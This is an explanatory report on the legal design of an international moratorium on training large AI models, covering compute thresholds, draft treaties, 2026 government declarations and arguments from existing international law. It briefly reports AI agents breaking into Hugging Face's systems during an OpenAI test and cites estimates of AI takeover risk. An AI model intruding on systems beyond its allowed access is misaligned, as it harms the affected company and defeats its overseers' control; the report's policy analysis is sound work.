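# An international moratorium on training large AI models: the legal questions and how scholars answer them

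## What would a moratorium on training large AI models be, and who is asking for one?

A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. An international moratorium on training large AI models would be a treaty in which states promise to stop, and to make their companies stop, training models with more than a certain amount of computation. Most advocates of a moratorium want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. No such treaty is in force, though private groups have drafted several. Governments asked for something milder in the international declarations they signed in the autumn of 2026.

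### Training runs and compute

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. To train a language model, a computer uses the current parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call the first and most expensive stage pretraining. Further training then shapes the model for particular tasks.

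Nobody programs a large AI model's abilities line by line. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, stressed in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that the internal workings of these systems remain opaque even to their developers. No one can say with confidence before training starts what the finished model will be able to do, so a law that applies before training has to be based on something else, most obviously the amount of computation.

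Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the standard design of language model, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would put it just under the line of 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk".

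One can calculate the same figure from the hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve only 40% of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish the run in about 17 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can therefore roughly check what the developer reports. The hardware is also hard to hide. Miotti points out that the largest data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images, and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips.

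Compute is still only a stand-in for what people worry about. As algorithms improve, models need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models each year. Miotti concedes that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. He takes this as a reason to hurry, but it is equally a reason to doubt that an agreed threshold would hold for long. A treaty that measured only pretraining would also miss whatever a developer adds in later stages.

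A rule on training applies earlier than a rule on use. Most product regulation applies only once someone sells or deploys the product. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and its developer can run it internally for months without selling it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. A law on commercial release would not have covered that. The drawback of acting earlier is that a limit on training stops useful models along with dangerous ones, before anybody has evidence about either.

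### Halt, cap, licence, slowdown

People use "pause" for several arrangements that have little in common legally.

A halt forbids training large models while it lasts, whereas a cap allows training up to a limit, which may be an amount of compute or a level of ability. A compute threshold set near the size of today's largest runs is a cap for small developers but works as a halt for the leading ones, which is why the two words are so often confused. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman floated a cap on ability on 30 November 2026, with flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. That difference would be hard for a regulator to measure.

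Under a licensing system, developers may train a model only after satisfying an authority. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has organised several of the public calls, wants this for most advanced systems. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Aguirre (2026), asked every country to require licensing before both development and release. He also asked for a halt to only the most dangerous capabilities, and named recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next.

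A voluntary slowdown binds only the company that announces it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disclosed one on the same day as the OpenAI statement. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend). It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Smaller internal research continued. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its conditions are met. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal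 risk.

Amodei does not argue that voluntary measures are enough either. His essay proposes principles for American legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists: risk assessments before training as well as before release, compulsory testing and audits, independent evaluators with access close to that of employees, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve its successor, and safety standards that get stricter as models become more capable. Authorities could stop a training run that did not meet the requirements. This would be close to a licensing system with a limit on the pace of development, but as national law it would not bind laboratories outside American jurisdiction.

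### How a treaty comes to bind anyone

The general rules stand in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. None of them mentions AI, and applying them to a moratorium is straightforward at this level. (The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. It accepts much of the content as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice.)

After states negotiate and adopt a treaty's text, each state decides whether to join. Where the treaty calls for ratification, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's terms. Ratification is the formal act of consent, and usually follows parliamentary approval. Even after a state ratifies, the main terms do not bind it until the treaty enters into force, commonly after a set number of ratifications.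 The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, needed 65 ratifications, and entered into force in April 1997.

In September 2026, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights organisation, argued against proposals for a global agreement. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that negotiations would take years while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing European rules and the laws against hacking. His argument is a reason not to rely on a treaty alone. It is a weaker reason to think a treaty useless, since EU and US enforcement would not reach a laboratory with no business in either place.

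Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, known as its parties. It usually places no obligations on companies, even though they do most of the training. Each party promises that no one under its jurisdiction will carry out a forbidden training run, and must then pass the statute, staff the regulator and punish offenders. If its parliament never acts, the state is in breach, and the Vienna Convention does not let it use its domestic law as an excuse.

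### The public calls, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not do so quickly. The laboratories did not stop. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gathered signatures from many leading researchers and executives for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for any particular measure.

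The next large call, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser under Barack Obama, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The British peer Lord Hunt, who supports the statement, summarises its terms in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*: work should stop until there is scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

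The two texts differ in almost every legal respect. The 2023 letter used an existing model as its threshold and set a minimum length in months. The 2025 statement covers a kind of AI that did not yet exist, and it sets two conditions for ending the ban without saying who decides whether they are met. A public appeal can leave that open, but a treaty would have to specify who decides.

Early in 2026, calls for a moratorium were still mostly addressed to companies, which were waiting for each other to act. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. After the Hugging Face incident, the calls became more frequent and split into two groups. More than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the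 Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column that favors redirecting computing power to medicine and other public uses instead. Amodei adopted the phrase in an essay in September and used it again in November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses "pacing" in a sense that excludes a moratorium. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The first reason is an objection to a halt by one side. A treaty that China kept would answer it, so its force depends on whether China would join and whether others could verify its compliance. The other two reasons would count against even a treaty that everyone obeyed.

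Miotti (2026) made the opposing demand in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, asked Congress both to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence. Christiano (2026) takes a position somewhere between the two sides in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano, who is on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, thought the chance of an AI takeover was about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought the world should probably slow down now so that it can slow down more sharply later.

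### Where governments stand in December 2026

The most widely backed statement by governments is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. Press reports counted 22 countries, but two signatories are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and admit independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The text specifies no threshold and, as DCNews noted in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea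 inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, does not ask anyone to block or slow research.

France and Britain were absent from that list. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced a separate declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies. A day after the meeting, Stanciuc's news report *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) counted six states, without Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone. The passage closest to a moratorium commits developers to mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use", but does not say when they must use them. The declaration has no clause on ratification or entry into force and reads as a political commitment. According to Libnanews' *International security of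 the AI* (2026), Britain plans to make AI a leading priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, while Japan's prime minister stressed that states may supervise models in different ways.

The United States and China, the two states whose consent matters most, signed neither text. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN in September, and in November declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. His administration has preferred a voluntary accord with American developers, which includes placing outside evaluators in their laboratories. China's public statements are warmer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should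 work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's reported statement falls well short of an agreement to limit training.

According to the US Treasury secretary, the two leaders agreed at the same meeting that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and the Vienna Convention covers only written agreements. An oral agreement can still be binding under general international law, but without a text it would be hard to show that either side meant to accept a legal duty. The two governments also have an AI safety channel, agreed in September, and their leaders expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December.

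Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, so the White House Accord on Super Intelligence concerns the models that companies already build and contains no ban. A treaty would have to define the term for its signatories to know what they were agreeing to.

### Who is arguing about the law

A few academic international lawyers have recently taken up the subject. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) called in September for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a Yale professor, was formerly the State Department's chief lawyer. Specialist bodies such as the Institute for Law & AI work on narrower questions of regulation and treaty design. A third group, technical governance researchers, studies chips, data centres and monitoring to inform policy, for instance at the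 Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. This group has produced most of the draft treaties, and few of the drafters are international lawyers.

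## What do the draft treaties say?

The most complete drafts date from 2023 and late 2025. All of them would require states to stop AI training above a fixed size. They differ on whether people could keep using existing models, whether researchers could keep looking for better methods, and who could later change the limit.

### Where the drafts come from

In mid-2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association of people worried about AI, invited students of law, philosophy and related subjects to draft a moratorium treaty of no more than ten pages. Above the Law's *Advancing AI Safety* (2023), a sponsored announcement on a legal news site, called for an indefinite stop to general research on AI capabilities. The organisers' brief, *Student competition for drafting a treaty*, took its list of demands from an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute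 (MIRI), who had argued that a pause was not enough. The campaign received 43 entries. Most of the six judges were practising lawyers or taught law, and first prize went to Neil Arven Tiozon, Jayson Corregidor and Anna Czarina Lee, who entered as a team, according to a later campaign newsletter.

A blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) appeared the same year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites it. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called for a treaty with four components: compute thresholds that fall over time, a joint safety laboratory modeled on CERN, shared access to models within safe limits, and a commission to monitor compliance. The letter gives no figures for any of the four, so nobody could apply them to an actual training run.

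*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) does supply figures. Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, wrote it with the policy researcher Akash Wasil. It has fourteen short articles and borrows from TAISC, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Two longer drafts followed in 2025. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The annotators admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". In November, four members of MIRI's technical governance team reworked the text as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Much of the wording is identical, but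 the institutions are quite different.

### What would be forbidden

The competition brief would forbid training any model, or combination of models, with more than 500 million parameters. This is a very low limit, a third of the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. It also wouldn't cap compute, because a developer could train a model of 499 million parameters on any amount of text. Under the brief's blunter measures, states would shut down large clusters of AI chips, make it a crime to develop human-level AI or superintelligence, and ban the use of quantum computers in all AI work.

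Miotti uses two compute thresholds. Each party must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers and users of systems between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold must show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. A separate clause forbids human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

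Both 2025 drafts also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit Scher and colleagues call the Strict Threshold. They set it a little below the frontier of the time to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need advance notice and approval, and smaller runs are free of oversight.

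The 10²² figure is based on what a small set of chips can do. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform that many operations, so hobbyists would be unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident. A developer with sixteen undeclared chips would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. Larger clusters would have to be kept in declared and monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, and they use compute only as a proxy for that.

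### Existing models, armies and research

Miotti's draft forbids possessing as well as developing models above the threshold and makes no exception for existing ones, so it would apply to anyone who keeps a downloaded copy. This would be nearly impossible to enforce today. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 such models existed by mid-2025, many with openly released weights (the file of parameters), and concluded that a treaty could not feasibly stop people from using them. They allow that use to continue but restrict changes to the models by counting any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which is subject to the ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

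Miotti's ban explicitly covers "civilian or military" systems. The 2025 drafts also cover military programmes, but less clearly. They ban training runs by a party itself as well as by anyone in its jurisdiction, and an army is part of the state. Their list of possible exceptions includes medical technology and self-driving vehicles but not defence. A careful drafter would still add Miotti's words, since defence ministries have an interest in reading the ban narrowly.

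The drafts differ most on research. The competition brief would end all large-scale research on AI capabilities. Miotti's draft has no research ban, and although its first article defines "algorithmic improvement", none of its obligations use the term. The 2025 drafts restrict research directly. The restricted categories in Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* include better methods for creating frontier models, ways to train across scattered or consumer hardware, advances in making AI chips, and AI paradigms beyond machine learning. Taken literally, that last category covers the kind of logic-based programming that universities have taught for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it unavoidable here because better algorithms would undo a limit on compute.

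### The governing body and the members

Miotti's draft treaty creates no institution itself, but its parties promise to negotiate in good faith to establish an agency that would enforce the treaty, adjust its thresholds and study powerful AI. They also promise to negotiate an end to an AI arms race. This promise closely follows Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament since 1970. Those powers still have nuclear weapons, so Article VI is not an encouraging model for a treaty that needs to work quickly.

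The book draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a secretariat and an Executive Council of 15. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats and the parties elect the other ten. Most decisions need a simple majority. If the agency does not respond to a notified training run within 30 days, the developer may proceed, but the agency can extend this period any number of times.

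Scher and colleagues replaced this with a Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. Each can veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. Any training run above 10²² FLOP in any party's territory would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects who holds power over AI, and that an agreement can respond faster if few states must consent to changes.

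Any state could join Miotti's treaty, which would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Two states with no large data centres could therefore bring its compute cap into force, and although the cap is meant to be global, it would bind only those two states.

The 2025 drafts are designed for nearly every state to join. As a strong inducement, they would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is a difficulty because most states do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues would copy its position under the NPT: Taiwan is not a party, but has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

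| | *Student competition for drafting a treaty* | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden act** | Training above the limit; large-scale capabilities research | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using systems above the limit | Training above the limit; developing or deploying superintelligence | Same as the book draft |
| **Limit** | 500 million parameters | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | Same as the book draft |
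| **Regulated band** | None | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, under national rules | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, with agency approval | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, with US and Chinese approval |
| **Existing models** | No separate rule; large chip clusters close | Ban applies above the limit | Use continues; post-training ceiling | Same as the book draft |
| **Military programmes** | No separate rule | Expressly covered | Covered by implication | Covered by implication |
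| **Research** | General halt to large-scale capabilities work | No ban | Ban on listed subjects | Ban on listed subjects, plus a list of approved methods |
| **Institution** | An oversight body, details left to entrants | Negotiations to create an agency | Agency with a 15-seat Council | Technical body under a US–China Council |
| **Joining** | Left to entrants | Open to all; in force after two ratifications | Aims at all states; non-parties lose access to AI chips | US and China lead; same exclusion of non-parties |

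### One training run, four answers

Suppose a company in a state that is party to the treaty trains a new model with 40 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. By the usual formula this takes

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The company then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. This stage takes another 2 × 10²³ operations, three quarters of them to generate the attempts and one quarter to update the parameters. The total is 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

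The whole project is illegal under the competition brief because the model is 80 times too large. Miotti's draft places the model just below the Moratorium Threshold, so the company may go ahead if it meets its own government's safeguards.

The book draft treats the two stages separately. Pretraining falls in the band that needs approval, so the government must report the run beforehand, hand over the training code and give the agency supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the company may start. The reinforcement learning, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, exceeds the post-training ceiling and is forbidden. Scher and colleagues would classify both stages the same way, but pretraining could not start until both inspectors had signed.

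Even that answer for the 2025 drafts is open to argument. They define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. If that process includes generating the attempts, the second stage is twice the permitted size. If it includes only the updates, the stage takes 5 × 10²² FLOP and needs approval, as the first stage does. The text lists reinforcement learning as a form of training, which favours counting both, but it gives no rule for counting the operations.

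The company might also relabel the stage as pretraining, which under the same definitions includes reinforcement learning done before the model is adapted to a particular task. If the company describes its problems as general, it can call everything pretraining and stay below 10²⁴.

Another problem is that Scher and colleagues may not have meant the ceiling to apply to this model, since they explain it in their commentary as a rule for models that predate the agreement. But the operative article forbids "any post-training run" above the ceiling, and a court applying the Vienna Convention would begin with the ordinary meaning of those words. It would give little weight to commentary by private drafters unless the negotiating states had adopted it.

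### What counts as compute

International lawyers have published little on the wording of these drafts, but general treaty law and some arithmetic are enough to find further trouble.

Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most training computation in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which are faster but less precise, so a literal reading of his definition would count almost none of that computation. If four 8-bit operations are counted as one 32-bit operation, based on the number of bits, a developer training in 8-bit could perform four times as many operations as the cap appears to allow. Scher and colleagues instead count either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so moving to a smaller format never lowers the total.

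Splitting the work is harder to prevent. The 2025 thresholds apply to each run, and the definitions do not settle when one run ends and another begins. A developer could propose ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²² FLOP each, all below the ceiling but together nine times the ceiling. The inspectors could refuse, since each round needs their approval, but they would be relying on their discretion because the rule does not cover this case. Miotti avoids this problem by measuring the compute required to develop a *system*, but the word "required" creates another. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could argue that an efficient engineer would have needed only half.

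Developers can also use training data to get around the compute limit. They often have a large existing model write training text for a smaller new one, which then benefits from the large model's compute. Because the large model's operations do not adjust any model's parameters, they probably do not count toward the limit in the 2025 drafts. Scher and colleagues do include data generation among the methods that their technical body may control, so the body could forbid the practice without counting it toward the 10²⁴ limit.

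The definitions of AI are no firmer. Miotti defines human-level AI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A lawyer could argue that several models on sale today already do, which would make them illegal at any level of compute. His draft also requires states to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware without giving a number. The 2025 drafts define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the drafts instead presume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. The definition gives developers no way to rebut this presumption, so a hospital consortium that trained an oversized diagnostic model without permission would be treated the same as a laboratory trying to build superintelligence.

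Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. They have a fair reason for the breadth, since a treaty that covered only today's kind of machine learning would give researchers an incentive to move to another kind.

### A limit that weakens every year

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a run at the fixed limit would after *t* years be worth

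10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP

at the efficiency of the starting date. After two years that is 9 × 10²⁴, more than the estimated 5 × 10²⁴ behind gpt-oss-120B, one of the openly released models they use for comparison. After four years it is about 8 × 10²⁵. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to divide the limit by three every year, and in a little over four years it would reach 10²², the amount that sixteen H100 chips can perform in a week.

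Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An annual review could easily come too late after a similar jump. The estimates cover a period when researchers were free to publish and compete, so an effective research ban would slow the decline in compute needed. Any figure for how much would be a guess, and this is probably the weakest part of the 2025 drafts. The threshold would be out of date within a few years without such a ban, but enforcing one would mean policing what thousands of people think about at work.

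A training limit does not cover some ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which changes no parameters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the trend toward such methods and say that their agreement would probably suffice if states adopted it soon, but that delay could make it inadequate.

### Who may move the limit

Because the threshold must keep falling, somebody needs the authority to lower it. Miotti provides for a yearly conference in Geneva to review the figures but gives it no voting rule and no express power to adopt new figures. That power belongs to the agency, which does not yet exist. Until it does, lowering the threshold would require an ordinary amendment, which under the Vienna Convention binds only the parties that accept it. The agency is also supposed to study highly powerful AI, yet every state where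 it might do so must forbid the possession of systems above the threshold.

To allow fast changes, the 2025 drafts let the Director-General revise the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research with immediate effect if waiting would pose a security risk. A change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. In the book draft, ten of the Council's 15 members make a quorum and a majority of those voting is enough, so six states could set a new limit for every party. Under the November agreement, the United States and China could do so on their own.

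States can lawfully consent in advance to decisions of this kind. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed parties can tighten the controls on listed chemicals, and the result binds every party. But every party to the Protocol has a vote, whereas parties to the November agreement other than the United States and China have none. The technical body may also authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities that its Director-General considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. France or India, for example, would be promising to obey a limit that its two strongest competitors could tighten, or waive for chosen activities. Scher and colleagues leave the Council open to more members, and negotiations would probably begin with its membership.

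One commenter on the forum post *New report* answered the complaint that the agreement has no exit plan by saying that the governing body could make judgment calls once developers produced credible evidence of safety. The commenter thought anything more specific would be pretence. That may be right about the science, but it is less persuasive as law, because a parliament asked to ratify the agreement will want to know which decisions it is giving away and by what standard others will make them.

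### Who has to obey

All three drafted treaties place their main duties on states, as treaties usually do, and the competition brief relies on national criminal laws. But a training run may involve several states. A company headquartered in one country can rent chips in a second and employ its engineers in a third. Each state must act against training "within its jurisdiction", a phrase that can cover events on its territory and the conduct of its nationals abroad. All three states may therefore have this duty, and none of the texts states which must act first.

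The November text also uses weaker verbs than the book draft, in which a party "shall not" develop superintelligence, the usual language of legal obligation. Scher and colleagues changed many such clauses to the plain present, so that a party "does not" develop it, but kept "shall" in others, including the duty to report training runs. Their change of name from "treaty" to "agreement" has no legal effect, since the Vienna Convention applies whatever states call a text. The mixture of verbs might have an effect, because a government that wanted to escape the central promise could argue that the drafters chose the softer form on purpose. A court would look at the whole document, however, and would probably find it binding.

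Scher and colleagues expect real negotiators to redraft the text and perhaps to spread it over several agreements. They also warn that their many arms control precedents show that states can accept such provisions, not that the provisions would work for AI. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded in the abstract that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

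## Does existing international law already require states to restrain dangerous AI training?

Existing law probably requires states to take reasonable care that AI training on their territory does not cause serious harm abroad. It does not require them to stop training, and no treaty or court has set a size above which a training run is unlawful. A moratorium like those in the drafts would therefore need new consent from states. Its advocates could still cite the existing duties to press governments to negotiate, or to defend a state that restricts training before others do.

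In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a detailed case that every state already has a legal obligation to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. The three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and their paper appeared in the Michigan Journal of International Law.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but they generally agree that it is above zero.
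2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment.
3. The right to life obliges states to prevent foreseeable deaths as well as to refrain from killing.
4. For threats that are grave and uncertain, the precautionary principle tells states how to carry out that duty: they may not wait for proof.
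5. States must therefore regulate AI development, including development by private companies.

For the first step, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. They add that these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or more, but this seems to combine two surveys. The 10% figure matches a separate survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which about half the respondents put the odds at 10% or more and the median was 5%. The error matters little to the argument, which requires only a risk that nobody can rule out.

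The third step is needed because human rights law binds states and not companies. Businesses are expected to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles of 2011, but the principles are not legally binding. A government that builds AI itself has a direct duty not to take life arbitrarily, and Druzin and colleagues think no research or defence goal could ever make extinction a proportionate side effect. When a company builds the AI, the government's duty is to supervise the company. It doesn't matter that the immediate threat might come from a machine, because in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had failed to protect the residents of a mountain town from mudslides.

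There is also a practical reason to bring in human rights. A claimant who relied on precaution alone would struggle to find an international court with jurisdiction, whereas several human rights bodies already hear complaints. Climate campaigners have also turned to these bodies.

### Is precaution a general principle of law?

Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, lists general principles of law as a source of law alongside treaties and custom. In draft conclusions of 2023, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, described two ways to establish such a principle. It may be common to the world's various legal systems and suitable for use between states, or states may have recognised it as intrinsic to the international legal system. To establish custom, one must instead show a general practice that states follow because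 they believe the law requires it.

Druzin and colleagues do not apply these tests one at a time. They cite treaties that adopt precaution for the ozone layer, the climate, biodiversity, toxic chemicals and genetically modified organisms, and courts and commentators who describe it as a principle of environmental law or an emerging custom. They then extend precaution to public health, and from there to technology in general, where their best authorities are the courts of the European Union. Those courts interpret EU law, so their rulings are little evidence of what China or the United States has accepted.

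They fairly list the contrary authorities in their footnotes. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that precaution still lacked an authoritative formulation outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who favours a strong duty of precaution for the environment, argued in 2007 that general international law does not extend the principle beyond the environment.

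Druzin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle was always meant to protect people. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which contains the best-known version of the principle, puts human beings at its centre, so it would be strange if the principle protected fish stocks from an uncertain threat but not humanity. This is a good reason for states to extend the principle, but it is weaker evidence that they have done so, and a general principle exists only if states recognise it.

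The argument may not need precaution to be a free-standing principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, advising on states that sponsor seabed mining companies, treated precaution as part of due diligence, the duty to take reasonable measures against harm. It said that a sponsoring state fails in this duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". On that view, uncertainty affects how careful a state must be under a duty it already has. The second step of the argument could then be much more modest, provided that some other rule creates the duty.

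### What the right to life requires

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life and forbids arbitrary killing. The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, interprets the article in General Comment 36 as requiring states to act with due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. Under this interpretation, a state can breach its duty even if nobody dies. The comment explicitly endorses precaution, but only for environmental harm. States give weight to the Committee's interpretations but are not bound by them.

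European case law also has a narrower test. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), about a family whom the police had failed to protect from an obsessive teacher, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. Druzin and colleagues answer that this test suits police protection, and that the Court takes a wider view of dangerous activities. They cite *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), about a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip that killed 39 people living beside it.

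That case helps them less than they suggest. Two years before the explosion, an expert report had warned the authorities about methane at that tip. The date of an explosion was uncertain but the mechanism was well understood, whereas with AI, scientists disagree about the mechanism too. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers that rising seas might pose to Torres Strait islanders 10 to 15 years ahead. The case shows that a threat needn't be imminent for the Committee to examine it. But the majority found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, and a government accused over AI would make the same argument.

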